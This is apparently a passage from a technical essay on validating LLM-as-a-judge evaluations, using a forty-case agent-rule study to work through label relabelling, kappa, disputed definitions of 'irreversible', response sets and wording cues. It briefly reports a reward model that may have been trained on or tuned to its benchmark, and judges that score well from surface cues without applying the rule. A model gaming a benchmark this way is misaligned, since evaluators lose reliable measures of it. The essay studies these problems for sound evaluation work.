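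Someone who is not an author should settle the remaining disagreements, still without seeing the author labels or the verdicts, and may leave a case undecided. The researchers should keep every annotator's original labels and report who the annotators were. *Whose Gold?* (2026) gives a practical reason for this, because two of the four datasets wanted for its study of differences between groups of annotators were useless for that purpose when nobody had kept the annotators' identities.

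Finally, the researchers score the judge under both sets of labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports its key results this way. A model had helped to label 48 items, and the author relabelled them blind, agreeing with the original labels on 39 (kappa 0.648). Because the author did the relabelling, this checks the model's labels but not the author's own reading.

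### What six reversed labels do to the score

Suppose the relabelling reverses 6 of the 40 labels. This is realistic, since the labels given by Chen and colleagues' readers differed from the intended ones for 42 of 288 edits, about the same proportion.

The judge originally matched 38 labels and disagreed with two. Reversing a label turns a match into an error or an error into a match. If *k* of the judge's two errors are among the six reversed labels, the judge now matches 38 − (6 − *k*) + *k* labels, or 32 + 2*k*.

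| Judge's errors among the six reversed labels | Matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 80% |
| 1 | 34 | 85% |
| 2 | 36 | 90% |

So the 95% falls to between 80% and 90%. If the reversals fell on the cases at random, they would have a 72% chance of missing both errors and a 2% chance of covering both. In practice the overlap is likely to be larger, because a judge that applies the rule correctly will disagree with a wrong label.

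The same reasoning makes the judge suspect, because it disagreed with only two labels in the study and so must have agreed with at least four of the six wrong ones. Land and Bikel found a public example in Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model that agreed with 78% of the labels their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that its training data may have included the benchmark or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks, though they can't tell which from the responses alone. In the forty-case study, a more likely explanation is that the prompt gave the judge the researchers' misreading. Six labels are too few to prove this, but the researchers can rerun the judge with only the rule in its prompt and see whether the agreement persists.

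It also matters which class the reversed labels come from. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges decide whether two database entries refer to the same thing. Two blinded annotators together confirmed all of the "match" labels but only 82.7% of the "non-match" labels. Their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.902), so noisy annotation is unlikely to explain the gap.

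If all six reversals in the forty-case study changed violating cases to acceptable ones, the set would have 14 violating cases and 26 acceptable ones. The judge's sensitivity would be 13/14, or 14/14 if the violation it missed was among the six. Its specificity would fall from 95% to 73% (19/26) or 77% (20/26), so it would wrongly flag about a quarter of the acceptable requests.

Kappa would not reveal this. Its formula is

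κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators agree with 34 of the 40 author labels, so *p*ₒ is 0.85. Because the authors labelled exactly half the cases as violating, *p*ₑ is 0.5 however the annotators divide them. Kappa is therefore 0.70 whether the six reversals come from one class or from both. That would clear the 0.60 threshold in the plan described above, and many papers would call it substantial agreement. The researchers should therefore publish the full table of author labels against new labels, which takes up no more space than the kappa.

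### What twenty confirmed labels show

A relabelling may also confirm every label it checks. Yao and colleagues wrote 390 past cases for their study of how past cases affect approvals, and asked three annotators to judge 20 of them without seeing the author labels. The annotators' consensus matched the author label in all 20.

This is good evidence that most of the labels are sound, but 20 out of 20 does not mean that none of the others would fail. The formula for reading raw items applies again, with *p* as the share of labels that would fail such a check. Setting (1 − *p*)^20 to 5% gives

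*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The one-sided 95% upper bound on disagreement is thus about 14%, so the check does not rule out that the annotators would have rejected about fifty of the labels on the 390 past cases.

The bound assumes a random draw and covers only the past cases. Most of the labels were probably sound, though some were hard to set. Each past case was a borderline request with one to five details changed, and where a policy left room for discretion, the case author labeled the case by their own judgment. The result doesn't apply to the original borderline requests, which the researchers selected because one model was inconsistent on them. The comparison uses the three annotators' consensus, so it doesn't show how often they disagreed at first.

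In the forty-case study, the researchers might check a random half of the labels and confirm all 20. If four of the forty labels were wrong, this check would still have a 5.3% chance of missing all four. With five wrong labels, the chance of missing them all drops to 2.4%. A perfect result on half the set therefore can't rule out four wrong labels, which could lower the judge's accuracy from 95% to 85%. At about sixty words a case, the whole set is only about 2,400 words, so there is little reason to check only half.

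### A near-tie that relabelling separated

Wrong labels can also hide a difference between two judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns only a verdict with probabilities, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. In one test, the judges decided whether the supplied evidence supported each of 240 answers from HaluEval. Under the benchmark's labels, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7%.

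The researchers then relabelled every answer that at least one of the two judges had got wrong, along with a few controls. The labelling sheet omitted the benchmark's labels and the judges' verdicts, and included a "cannot determine" option.

| Under the benchmark's labels | Answers | Result of the relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges wrong | 26 | Both judges right on 24, label right on 1, undecided on 1 |
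| One judge wrong | 10 | GPT-6 right on 8, JEV right on 2 |
| Both judges right | 204 | 6 checked, all 6 labels confirmed |

With the corrected labels, JEV's errors fell from 30 to 10, for a score of 95.8%, and GPT-6's fell from 32 to 4, for a score of 98.3%. Most of the apparent errors had come from the benchmark, which had marked 23 answers as hallucinated although the evidence supported them. The near-tie became a 2.5-point lead for GPT-6 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.0).

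Li and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this check. A member of the research team did the labelling. The protocol called for a second person, but they used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead, and an author who already knew the overall results settled disagreements between the two. On HaluEval the author settled only 3 of the 42 relabelled answers, so those decisions can't account for most of the change. On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, the human and the model disagreed on 21 of 50 items, so the author had much more influence there.

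The choice of items to check is a bigger problem for the two new scores. Where both judges had disagreed with a label, reversing it could only raise their scores. Correcting a wrong label that both judges had matched would have lowered their scores, but the researchers checked only 6 of the 204 answers where both judges matched the label. The annotator confirmed all six labels, which by the same formula as before gives an upper bound of 39% on the rate of disagreement with such labels. Li and colleagues therefore call the corrected figures a sensitivity analysis and not a new accuracy. The lead of 2.5 points is better supported, because it depends only on the ten answers where the judges differed, and the annotator checked all ten.

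The researchers in the forty-case study face the same problem. After the run, they will naturally want to recheck the two cases where the judge disagreed with them. This review could raise the score, to 100% if they decide the judge was right both times, but it couldn't lower it. It would also skip the 38 cases where the judge agreed with them, which is where a shared misreading is most likely to be.

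## When careful readers disagree about the criterion

An annotator who rejects an author's label may have found a mistake, or she may read the rule differently from the author. A mistake is easy to settle, because the author will usually concede that the case is acceptable once somebody points out that Tom also wrote "It can go". In a dispute, both sides have read the whole case and the whole rule, and they still give different verdicts because a term in the rule has two reasonable meanings.

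*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where a task leaves out context that the reader needs, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. If a case omits whether a deleted file has a backup, the researchers can fix the ambiguity by adding a sentence. If annotators know about the backup and still disagree on whether the deletion is "irreversible", the researchers have to change the rule.

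### Deleting a file that has a backup

Suppose the company gives its agent a second rule, which forbids irreversible actions. The IT department backs up the file store every night. Does the agent break the rule if it deletes a backed-up file?

An action can count as irreversible if the agent cannot undo it with its own permissions (the undo reading), or only if nobody can restore the file as it was (the recovery reading). The recovery reading protects only the data, while the undo reading also spares staff from waiting for IT to restore a file. Here are eight proposals with their labels under each reading and one judge's verdicts.

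| Proposal | Undo reading | Recovery reading | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete a file that has no backup | Violating | Violating | Flags |
| 2. Delete a file that nobody has edited since last night's backup | Violating | Acceptable | Lets pass |
| 3. Move a file to a recycle bin from which the agent can restore it | Acceptable | Acceptable | Lets pass |
| 4. Delete a file that somebody edited after last night's backup | Violating | Violating | Flags |
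| 5. Delete an old file whose backup tape takes IT two weeks to retrieve | Violating | Acceptable | Lets pass |
| 6. Move a file to another folder | Acceptable | Acceptable | Lets pass |
| 7. Empty a recycle bin whose files are all in last night's backup | Violating | Acceptable | Flags |
| 8. Rename a file | Acceptable | Acceptable | Lets pass |

Under the undo reading, the judge is right on 6 of 8 proposals (75%). It misses two of the five violations and raises no false alarms. Under the recovery reading, the same verdicts are right on 7 of 8 (88%), with no missed violations and one false alarm. A company that saw only one result would worry about either missed violations or needless interruptions, depending on the reading. The number of violations also changes from five to two, so a set that is balanced under one reading may not be balanced under the other.

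### Agreement on the facts

Two annotators who differ over proposal 2 would probably agree that a backup exists and that only IT can restore it. They differ on which of these facts matters.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, also found that LLM judges who disagreed about which answer was better usually agreed about how the answers differed. Each of 21 judges picked the better answer in 50,013 pairs and separately compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which answer had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of comparisons. For one pair of answers about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, but all 19 found the same answer more specific. Seven human raters, given 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them, agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute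 comparisons.

The 85.9% is probably somewhat inflated, because Cao and colleagues left out two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the two texts, and counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Agreement was much lower on some attributes that often have a right answer (64.2% for factual accuracy and 66.0% for final-answer correctness), so some of the disagreement was error.

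To separate disagreements about the facts from disagreements about the criterion, annotators can record the facts on the labelling sheet before giving a verdict. For the backup cases, they might record whether a current copy exists and who can restore it. If two annotators record different facts, one of them has probably misread the case, or the case is unclear. If they record the same facts but give different verdicts, they disagree about what "irreversible" means.

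### A change of instruction that flipped 32 labels

Li (2026), in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, measured how much a definition can matter on public test items. The study compared two fast decision models, JEV and LAYA, on choices made by the software around an agent, such as whether a retrieved passage is relevant to a question. To estimate the noise in the labels, Li had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash relabel 360 cases without seeing the original labels or either model's answers. Its labels matched the originals on 90.0% of the items that both models got right, but only 12.7% of the items that both got wrong.

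Li then changed the relabelling instruction from strict to lenient for items that both models had got wrong. This flipped 32 of 114 labels (28.1%). Li attributes this mostly to items from BEIR, a collection of search datasets in which a passage can be relevant without answering the question. For example, a passage on the history of a drug could be relevant to a question about its side effects without mentioning any. Li had asked the models whether the passage helped to answer the question, so some of their "errors" may have been correct by that narrower criterion.

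The 28.1% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because it comes from items on which two models both contradicted the label, and disputed definitions are likely to be more common among those items. One language model supplied both sets of labels, so the result shows how much the instruction changed that model's labels. The same instruction might change human readers' labels more or less.

The same study contains a real counterpart to the eight proposals. Li had another model label 540 user requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy, which listed ten classes of request to refuse and seven to allow. These labels matched the datasets' labels on only 72.8% of the requests. DeepSeek's verdicts as a safety reviewer matched the policy labels on 91.1% and the datasets' labels on 75.0%. Because of a programming mistake, the first version of the study reported the 91.1% as agreement with the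 datasets' labels.

### What a forced choice hides

Most labelling sheets require a single verdict, which can hide a dispute. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this format forced choice. They use the term rating indeterminacy for items on which a rater may find more than one answer reasonable. Their alternative to forced choice is the response set, in which a rater marks every answer she finds reasonable. For proposal 2, an annotator could mark "violating", "acceptable" or both.

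Marking both answers differs from marking "insufficient information", because an annotator may know everything about the backup and still think either verdict is defensible.

A small calculation shows what forced choice loses. For one case, let *v* be the share of annotators who find only "violating" reasonable and *b* the share who find both answers reasonable. Let *f* be the chance that somebody who finds both reasonable picks "violating" when she has to choose. If nobody makes a slip, the expected share of "violating" verdicts is

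*v* + *f* · *b*.

Many combinations of these three numbers give the same result.

| Ten annotators | *v* | *b* | *f* | Expected "violating" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five see only "violating", five see only "acceptable" | 0.5 | 0 | – | 5 |
| All find both reasonable and pick at random | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All find both reasonable and pick the cautious answer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| All see only "violating" | 1 | 0 | – | 10 |

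If ten annotators find either verdict on a proposal reasonable but all reject it out of caution, their labels are the same as those of ten annotators who are certain it should be rejected. The labels would pass any agreement check, and a judge that accepted the proposal would disagree with all ten and be marked wrong, even though none of them thinks its verdict is unreasonable.

LLM judges also differ in how they tend to break ties. Guerdan and colleagues estimated how likely a judge was to include the positive answer in its response set when it chose the negative one. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. A judge's score may therefore depend partly on whether it breaks ties the way the annotators do.

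The study used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It selected the best judge by various measures of agreement with human ratings, then tested how well that judge decided which outputs to suppress and how well it estimated the number of outputs with a property such as toxicity. Judges selected on forced-choice ratings did as much as 31% worse than judges selected on response sets. An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, gives 34%, but that figure comes from five models and one dataset of toxic comments.

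For the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest on one agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in that estimate by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 31% is a worst case, and it depends partly on an assumed relation between people's forced choices and their response sets. The datasets contained only the forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of possible relations based on their estimates for the judges. Collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items recovered nearly all the benefit of having response sets throughout. An evaluator with forty cases can ask for a response set on every one.

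### What to do with the disputed cases

Suppose five annotators label the eight proposals. Three use the undo reading and two use the recovery reading, and each applies their reading without error. They agree on five proposals and split 3 to 2 on proposals 2, 5 and 7. The researchers can treat these three proposals in several ways.

| Treatment | Judge's score | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
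| Drop the disputed cases | 5/5, 100% | Higher than under either reading |
| Use the majority label | 6/8, 75% | Adopts the undo reading without saying so |
| Keep the distribution of labels | 6.4/8, 80% | Gives partial credit, with a maximum of 85% |
| Score under each named reading | 6/8 and 7/8 | Shows how much depends on the definition |

Dropping disputed cases usually raises the score, and the reason is simple arithmetic. On a disputed case, exactly one of the two readings makes the judge's verdict right. Whatever the judge does, it therefore averages 50% on these cases across the two readings. If it gets *u* of *n* undisputed cases right and there are *d* disputed ones, the average of its two scores is

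(*u* + *d*/2) / (*n* + *d*).

Here that is 6.5/8, or 81%. Removing the disputed cases leaves *u*/*n*, which is higher whenever the judge is right on more than half of the undisputed cases. This can still be lower than the better of the two scores, if the judge follows one reading more reliably than it handles the undisputed cases. Removing the disputed cases also discards hard cases that real proposals may resemble. Accepting either verdict on a disputed case inflates the score in much the same way, since the judge can't get it wrong.

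The majority label here depends on who happened to be in the group. If someone with the recovery reading had replaced one of the three annotators with the undo reading, all three labels would have changed and the judge would have scored 88%. Adding annotators makes the majority more stable, but the more popular reading still decides every disputed case, and the published labels don't show that another reading existed.

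Scoring the judge by the share of raters who agree with each verdict preserves their disagreement. In the table, the judge earns 0.4 of a point for each disputed proposal it lets pass and 0.6 for the one it flags. No judge that gives a single verdict per case can score above 6.8/8, so readers need to see that maximum next to the score. When a task can't be fully specified, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a related method, which is to run the judge repeatedly and compare how often it and the raters find each answer reasonable. This suits qualities such as toxicity, where researchers may want to predict opinion in a population, better than it suits a company rule, where it is hard to act on a finding that 60% of raters see a violation.

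Scoring under each named reading lets the company pick the score that matches its own understanding of the rule. This works only when the readings are few and somebody can state them. Three independent disputes with two readings each would already produce eight scores. It is still the best of the four treatments for a small study of an explicit rule, unless somebody with authority over the rule can settle its meaning first.

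### Criteria that change during grading

Even one person may read a rule differently at the end of a labelling session than at the start. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this among nine industry practitioners who built automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The practitioners graded outputs as good or bad, and a tool selected checks that agreed with their grades. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Even participants who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining them, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and concluded that people can't settle their criteria completely before they judge outputs. The study shows that drift happens, but with nine people and one assigned task, it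 can't establish how common drift is.

Language models also drift when they revise criteria. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), three models reviewed and revised rubrics on three datasets without human labels, and the rubrics moved towards each reviser's own standard. A revised rubric may therefore be clearer but measure something different. *Agreement Without Alignment* had a model rewrite the clauses that judges disputed most and, as a control, randomly chosen clauses. On SummEval, the judges agreed slightly less with human experts after the targeted edits than after the random ones, by 0.022 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two raters rank items. The interval for that difference just reached zero, so it may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the model resolved the disputes as the experts would have.

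In a small study, drift in the criterion is most dangerous after the judge has run. Researchers who see its verdicts on the backup cases may start to find the recovery reading more sensible, and adopting that reading raises the score from 75% to 88%. Because both readings are reasonable, no outsider could call the switch a mistake.

The researchers can reduce the problem by first labeling a dozen practice cases that won't count in the results, arguing about them, and revising the rule until they stop finding new questions. They then finalize the rule's wording and label the forty real cases. If a new question comes up during that labeling, they record their decision and recheck every case it affects before running the judge.

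### Settling a definition by decision

It may seem odd to study annotators' opinions about "irreversible", because whether a backed-up deletion counts is something that somebody at the company has to decide, not a fact that annotators can discover. In the same way, a city council has to decide whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle in a park. On this view, a 3-to-2 split among annotators shows that the company's rule has a gap but doesn't settle how to fill it.

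For an explicit rule with an identifiable owner, this objection is right. Guerdan and colleagues' own first recommendation is to tell raters how to resolve indeterminacy wherever possible. But if a decision settles the labels, the researchers should write it into the rule before they score anything. For example:

> An action is irreversible if the agent cannot undo it with its own permissions. A backup that only IT can restore does not make a deletion reversible.

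Under this decision, proposals 2, 5 and 7 count as violations. The company could equally have decided the other way, and a dated text lets readers see that the choice came before the result.

Written decisions don't remove all disagreement. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gave annotators rules for doubtful cases, such as requiring affirmative evidence for a positive label. Hired annotators and an internal group then labelled the whole benchmark separately. On research reports, the two groups reached a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 95.4% and 93.6%. On records of coding agents, the figures were 94.8% and 86.2%. Those records had up to 180 turns and required technical knowledge, so the wider gap may come more from missed details than from different readings of the rules.

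The judge may not follow the decision either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a small model, Mistral-7B, to reverse the meaning of each criterion for 1,000 medical conversations, leaving the conversations and answers unchanged. The judge's verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from LLaMA. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but some faulty reversals may have remained. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* is more encouraging: it found that a rubric's content affected a judge's strictness more than the choice of judge model did. The two results are compatible because a judge can become stricter overall without applying a particular definition correctly.

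Researchers can test their own judge by running the disputed cases twice, with a different definition in the prompt each time. A judge that follows its instructions will flag proposals 2, 5 and 7 under the undo definition and pass all three under the recovery definition. If it gives the same verdicts both times, the verdicts don't depend on the written definition, and the company can't change the judge's behaviour on such cases by rewording the rule.

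## Testing whether the wording gives the answer away

If violating cases are worded differently from acceptable ones, a judge can score well without applying the rule, even when the labels are correct and the definition is settled. Someone reading the cases one at a time can easily miss this difference, because it is a pattern across the whole set.

### How cues get into a test set

An author who writes both classes has the label in mind for each case. To make a deletion a violation, she may add a sentence saying the owner is on leave, which makes the case longer. She may have the colleague call the request urgent. She may even write that he wants the file gone "without Tom's permission", which states what the judge is supposed to work out. An acceptable request needs no such explanation, so it stays short and calm.

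The classic example comes from natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

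The workers had taken shortcuts. They often contradicted a premise by adding "no" or "nobody", and wrote hypotheses that followed from it by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Hypotheses that neither contradicted the premise nor followed from it were longer, often because the worker had added a purpose. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave a sample premise about two dogs running through a field. The sample hypotheses included "There are animals outdoors" and one about puppies running "to catch a stick".

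Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items by whether the hypothesis-only classifier got them right. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

The wording can also give the answer away when a language model writes the cases. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models write in similar ways.

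### Comparing lengths and word counts

The quickest test is to compare the average length of items in the two classes and count the words that appear mostly in one of them. This takes minutes and can reveal a serious fault. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that wrong answers in the question-answering part of HaluEval averaged 11.2 words and right ones 2.3.

The comparison should include anything else that reaches the judge, such as file names, dates and formatting. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) audited six benchmarks in which a model decides whether a request is safe given the scene in an image. In one, the unsafe images were larger, and a rule that called an image unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels was right on 82.3% of 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat this rule,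 with 88.4%.

In the forty-case study, paired edits should keep most wording the same across the two classes. But if the researchers wrote the violating versions more freely, the word "urgent" could appear in many of them.

| Gold label | Contains "urgent" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 17 | 20 |

A rule that flags every case containing "urgent" correctly classifies 14 violating and 17 acceptable cases, or 31 of 40 (77.5%), without using any information about owners or agreement. The judge's 95% should therefore be compared with 77.5% rather than 50%, which reduces its lead from 18 cases to 7.

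The nine cases where "urgent" suggests the wrong answer are the most informative. A judge that relied only on that word would get all nine wrong, but this judge made only two errors in total, so it got at least seven right. It must have used something else, though that could be another cue. The researchers should also check whether both errors fall among these nine cases. If errors were unrelated to the word, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so it would suggest that the word had some influence.

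A search through every word in the set will turn up some false alarms. A word that appears in 20 of the 40 cases and has nothing to do with the label still has a 2.6% chance of predicting it at least 70% of the time in one direction or the other. Among a hundred such words, two or three would do so. A split as uneven as 14 to 3 happens by chance only about one time in a thousand. Researchers can reduce false alarms by listing the words they suspect before they count.

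### Fitting a classifier and testing it on unseen templates

A simple classifier can combine several weak cues into a strong one. Namjoo and colleagues used six features of an answer: the number of negations, whether it opened with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of words. They fitted a logistic regression to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions about common misconceptions, each with a right and a wrong answer. The classifier labelled 68.9% of answers correctly without using the questions. Removing the negation count lowered its accuracy to 62.5%.

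Negation isn't an entirely artificial cue in these answers, because the right reply to a misconception is often "No". Researchers have to decide which features are irrelevant to their own rule. For example, urgent wording doesn't affect who owns a file, but it could be evidence that an email is fraudulent.

The classifier has to be tested on cases it wasn't fitted to, and related cases must all go in either the fitting set or the test set. Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to a question in the same part of the data. In the forty-case study, the researchers would fit the classifier on nine templates and test it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on each template once.

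Leaving out one case at a time would distort the result. Each template has two violating and two acceptable cases, so when one is left out, two of the remaining three have the opposite label. A classifier that recognises the template will then tend to predict the wrong label, and its low score may hide a real cue in the wording. If a template had mostly violating cases, recognising it would inflate the score instead.

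*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) shows why held-out material matters. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features in a classifier that detects malicious prompts, 28% lost at least half their value when a whole dataset was left out of fitting. Some of these features had separated malicious from harmless prompts very well in the datasets used for fitting.

With only forty cases, the classifier should have two or three features at most. To see what scores it can get by chance, the researchers can shuffle the labels within each template, refit the classifier and repeat this a few hundred times. If the real score is no better than most of the shuffled ones, they haven't found a cue.

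Failing to find a giveaway in the wording doesn't show that there is none. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Neither word revealed the label alone, but together they determined it. The same could happen with deletion requests if Leila's were violating on Tuesdays and acceptable on Fridays, while Omar's were the reverse. Separate counts of names and days would look balanced, even though the two together determined the label.

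Real data contain such combinations too. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only classifier just the last noun of the premise as additional input, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The noun "camera", for example, helped it classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, presumably because people in photographs tend to smile.

### Withholding the decisive fact

In a third test, the researchers remove the fact that settles each case and ask the judge for a verdict. For the deletion rule, they would remove the owner's name and the quoted message, leaving only the request. No reader could then apply the rule, so a score well above 50% means that the remaining text gives the answer away.

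Barrios and Barrios ran a version of this test by removing the image. On HoliSafe, one of the six benchmarks, the median model still identified the unsafe request in a pair about 83% of the time, roughly as well as with the image. The text of some requests named the danger. Barrios and Barrios regard this as a legitimate part of the task, but point out that a score that depends on it doesn't measure vision.

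In two other benchmarks, the paired safe and unsafe scenes came with the same request, so removing the image made the inputs identical, and all fourteen models scored exactly 50%. The same applies to cases that differ only in the deleted text. With the owner and the message removed, all four cases about Tom's travel costs are the same text, so a judge that answers consistently must get two right and two wrong. The test can only find cues outside the deleted text. If the violating cases all have "copy" in Tom's message, deleting the message also removes that cue.

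The researchers can also withhold the rule and ask the judge whether the agent should go ahead. If it still gets 38 of 40 right, its verdicts may come from cues or from common sense that happens to match the rule, and its score with the rule is weak evidence that it applies the written text. Judges can still agree fairly well without the standard they are supposed to apply. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM judges marked Thai bar-exam essays with and without the grading rules. Their agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the rules, but was still higher than the 0.36 among human examiners who had them.

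### Editing the cue

The tests on word counts and classifiers show that a judge could have used a cue, but not that it did. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied whether a model trained on SNLI and a related dataset used such cues. They selected examples that cue-based classifiers had labelled correctly, left the sentence with the cue unchanged and edited the context so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl was riding her ox in a desert, they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara.

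On 600 such examples, the model's accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change. It was 42% for the eighth, where a hypothesis that had been possible now followed from the premise. A classifier that saw only counts of words and short phrases scored 16% and 24% on the two halves of the set. The model had therefore learned to use the context in most cases, although its training data contained cues that would have let it ignore much of that context.

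Results from current judges support the same conclusion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that length and style were the best predictors of where two Gemma judges gave different scores to the same text. But shortening 24 of the texts by about a third changed the gap by only 0.02 standard deviations, and removing hedges and emphasis changed it by 0.04. The experiment ruled out effects larger than about 0.2. Barrios and Barrios also made a version of their benchmark in which image size no longer predicted the label. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 81.8% on both versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 79.2% to 79.5%. Both models had scored about as well as the size rule on the original version, but showed no sign of using it.

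For the forty-case study, the direct test is to remove "urgent" from the 17 cases that contain it and add it to the other 23. The rule doesn't mention urgency, so every gold label stays the same. A judge that flagged exactly the cases containing "urgent" would now be right on 9 of the 40 instead of 31. A judge that ignores the word will give the same verdicts as before and keep its 95% accuracy. If some verdicts change, the researchers can count how many and in which direction. Somebody should read the edited cases before the judge is run on them, since an added word can make a calm request sound odd.

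### Invariance and sensitivity

A judge that passes this test may still not apply the rule, because a judge that never changes its verdict passes too. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two things. Let *x* be a case, *T* an edit and *J* the judge's verdict. Invariance, *S*, is the chance that the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the correct verdict unchanged:

*S* = Pr[*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)].

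Sensitivity to meaning, *R*, is the chance that the verdict changes after an edit that changes the correct one:

*R* = Pr[*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)].

This *R* is different from the sensitivity calculated for the forty-case study.

Neither *S* nor *R* is enough alone. A judge that accepts everything has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both judges are useless, and averaging *S* and *R* gives each a score of 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that any combination of *S* and *R* is possible, so a judge with perfect invariance can still have any level of sensitivity.

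In their test of seven judges on overstated scientific claims, four kinds of edit widened a claim, for instance from "some" to "all", and three strengthened it, such as by removing a hedge. The control edits were supposed to change only the form. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them and a third did the judging. Three human annotators labelled 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. A pair entered the test only if most annotators confirmed the edit's intended effect, and the researchers dropped any kind of edit on which the annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

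A lenient judge and a strict one can differ in *S* and *R* merely because they use different cut-offs. Chen and colleagues therefore asked each judge for a grade and set the cut-off themselves, so that every judge had an *S* of at least 0.90. The averages were *S* = 0.945 and *R* = 0.319, as given earlier. The judges detected 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that strengthened it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive (*R* = 0.561) and Llama 4 Scout the least (0.093).

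The study's biggest gap is length. Two kinds of control edit made sentences longer, and both failed the agreement threshold, so *S* covers only changes of format, tone and word order. The 0.945 therefore does not show that length, one of the most common cues, has no effect on the judges. Other harmless edits might reveal more failures, which makes *S* an upper bound. *R* could be too low if the annotators wrongly confirmed some edits. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may detect more.

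The paper also describes its measurement as covering four domains but gives no results by domain. The abstract reports that instructions to be accurate have opposite effects on the two groups of edits, but the researchers write in the body that they haven't measured this.

In the forty-case study, the researchers can compute both numbers from verdicts they already have. Each template has a base case, one harmless edit and two edits that reverse the verdict, which makes 10 pairs for *S* and 20 for *R*. The wrongly flagged acceptable case breaks one harmless pair, so *S* is 9/10. *R* is 19/20, or 17/20 if the wrongly flagged case is a base case and the missed violation belongs to another template. Either value of *R* is far above Chen and colleagues' average. But if the edits that reversed the verdict also added the word "urgent", a judge that reacts to that word would also have a high *R*.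 *R* is therefore a valid measure only if the edits change nothing except the decisive fact.

### How much surface form reveals in public test sets

Chen and colleagues ran three predictors, all fixed in advance, on the five public sets. Each predictor used only surface features of the text. One used length alone, one used ten counts of features such as punctuation and hedging words, and one used short strings of characters. The table gives the best result for each set, with kappa to correct for chance.

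| Public set | Accuracy on pairs | Kappa on pairs | Kappa on single responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| RewardBench | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| HelpSteer2 | – | – | 0.068 |

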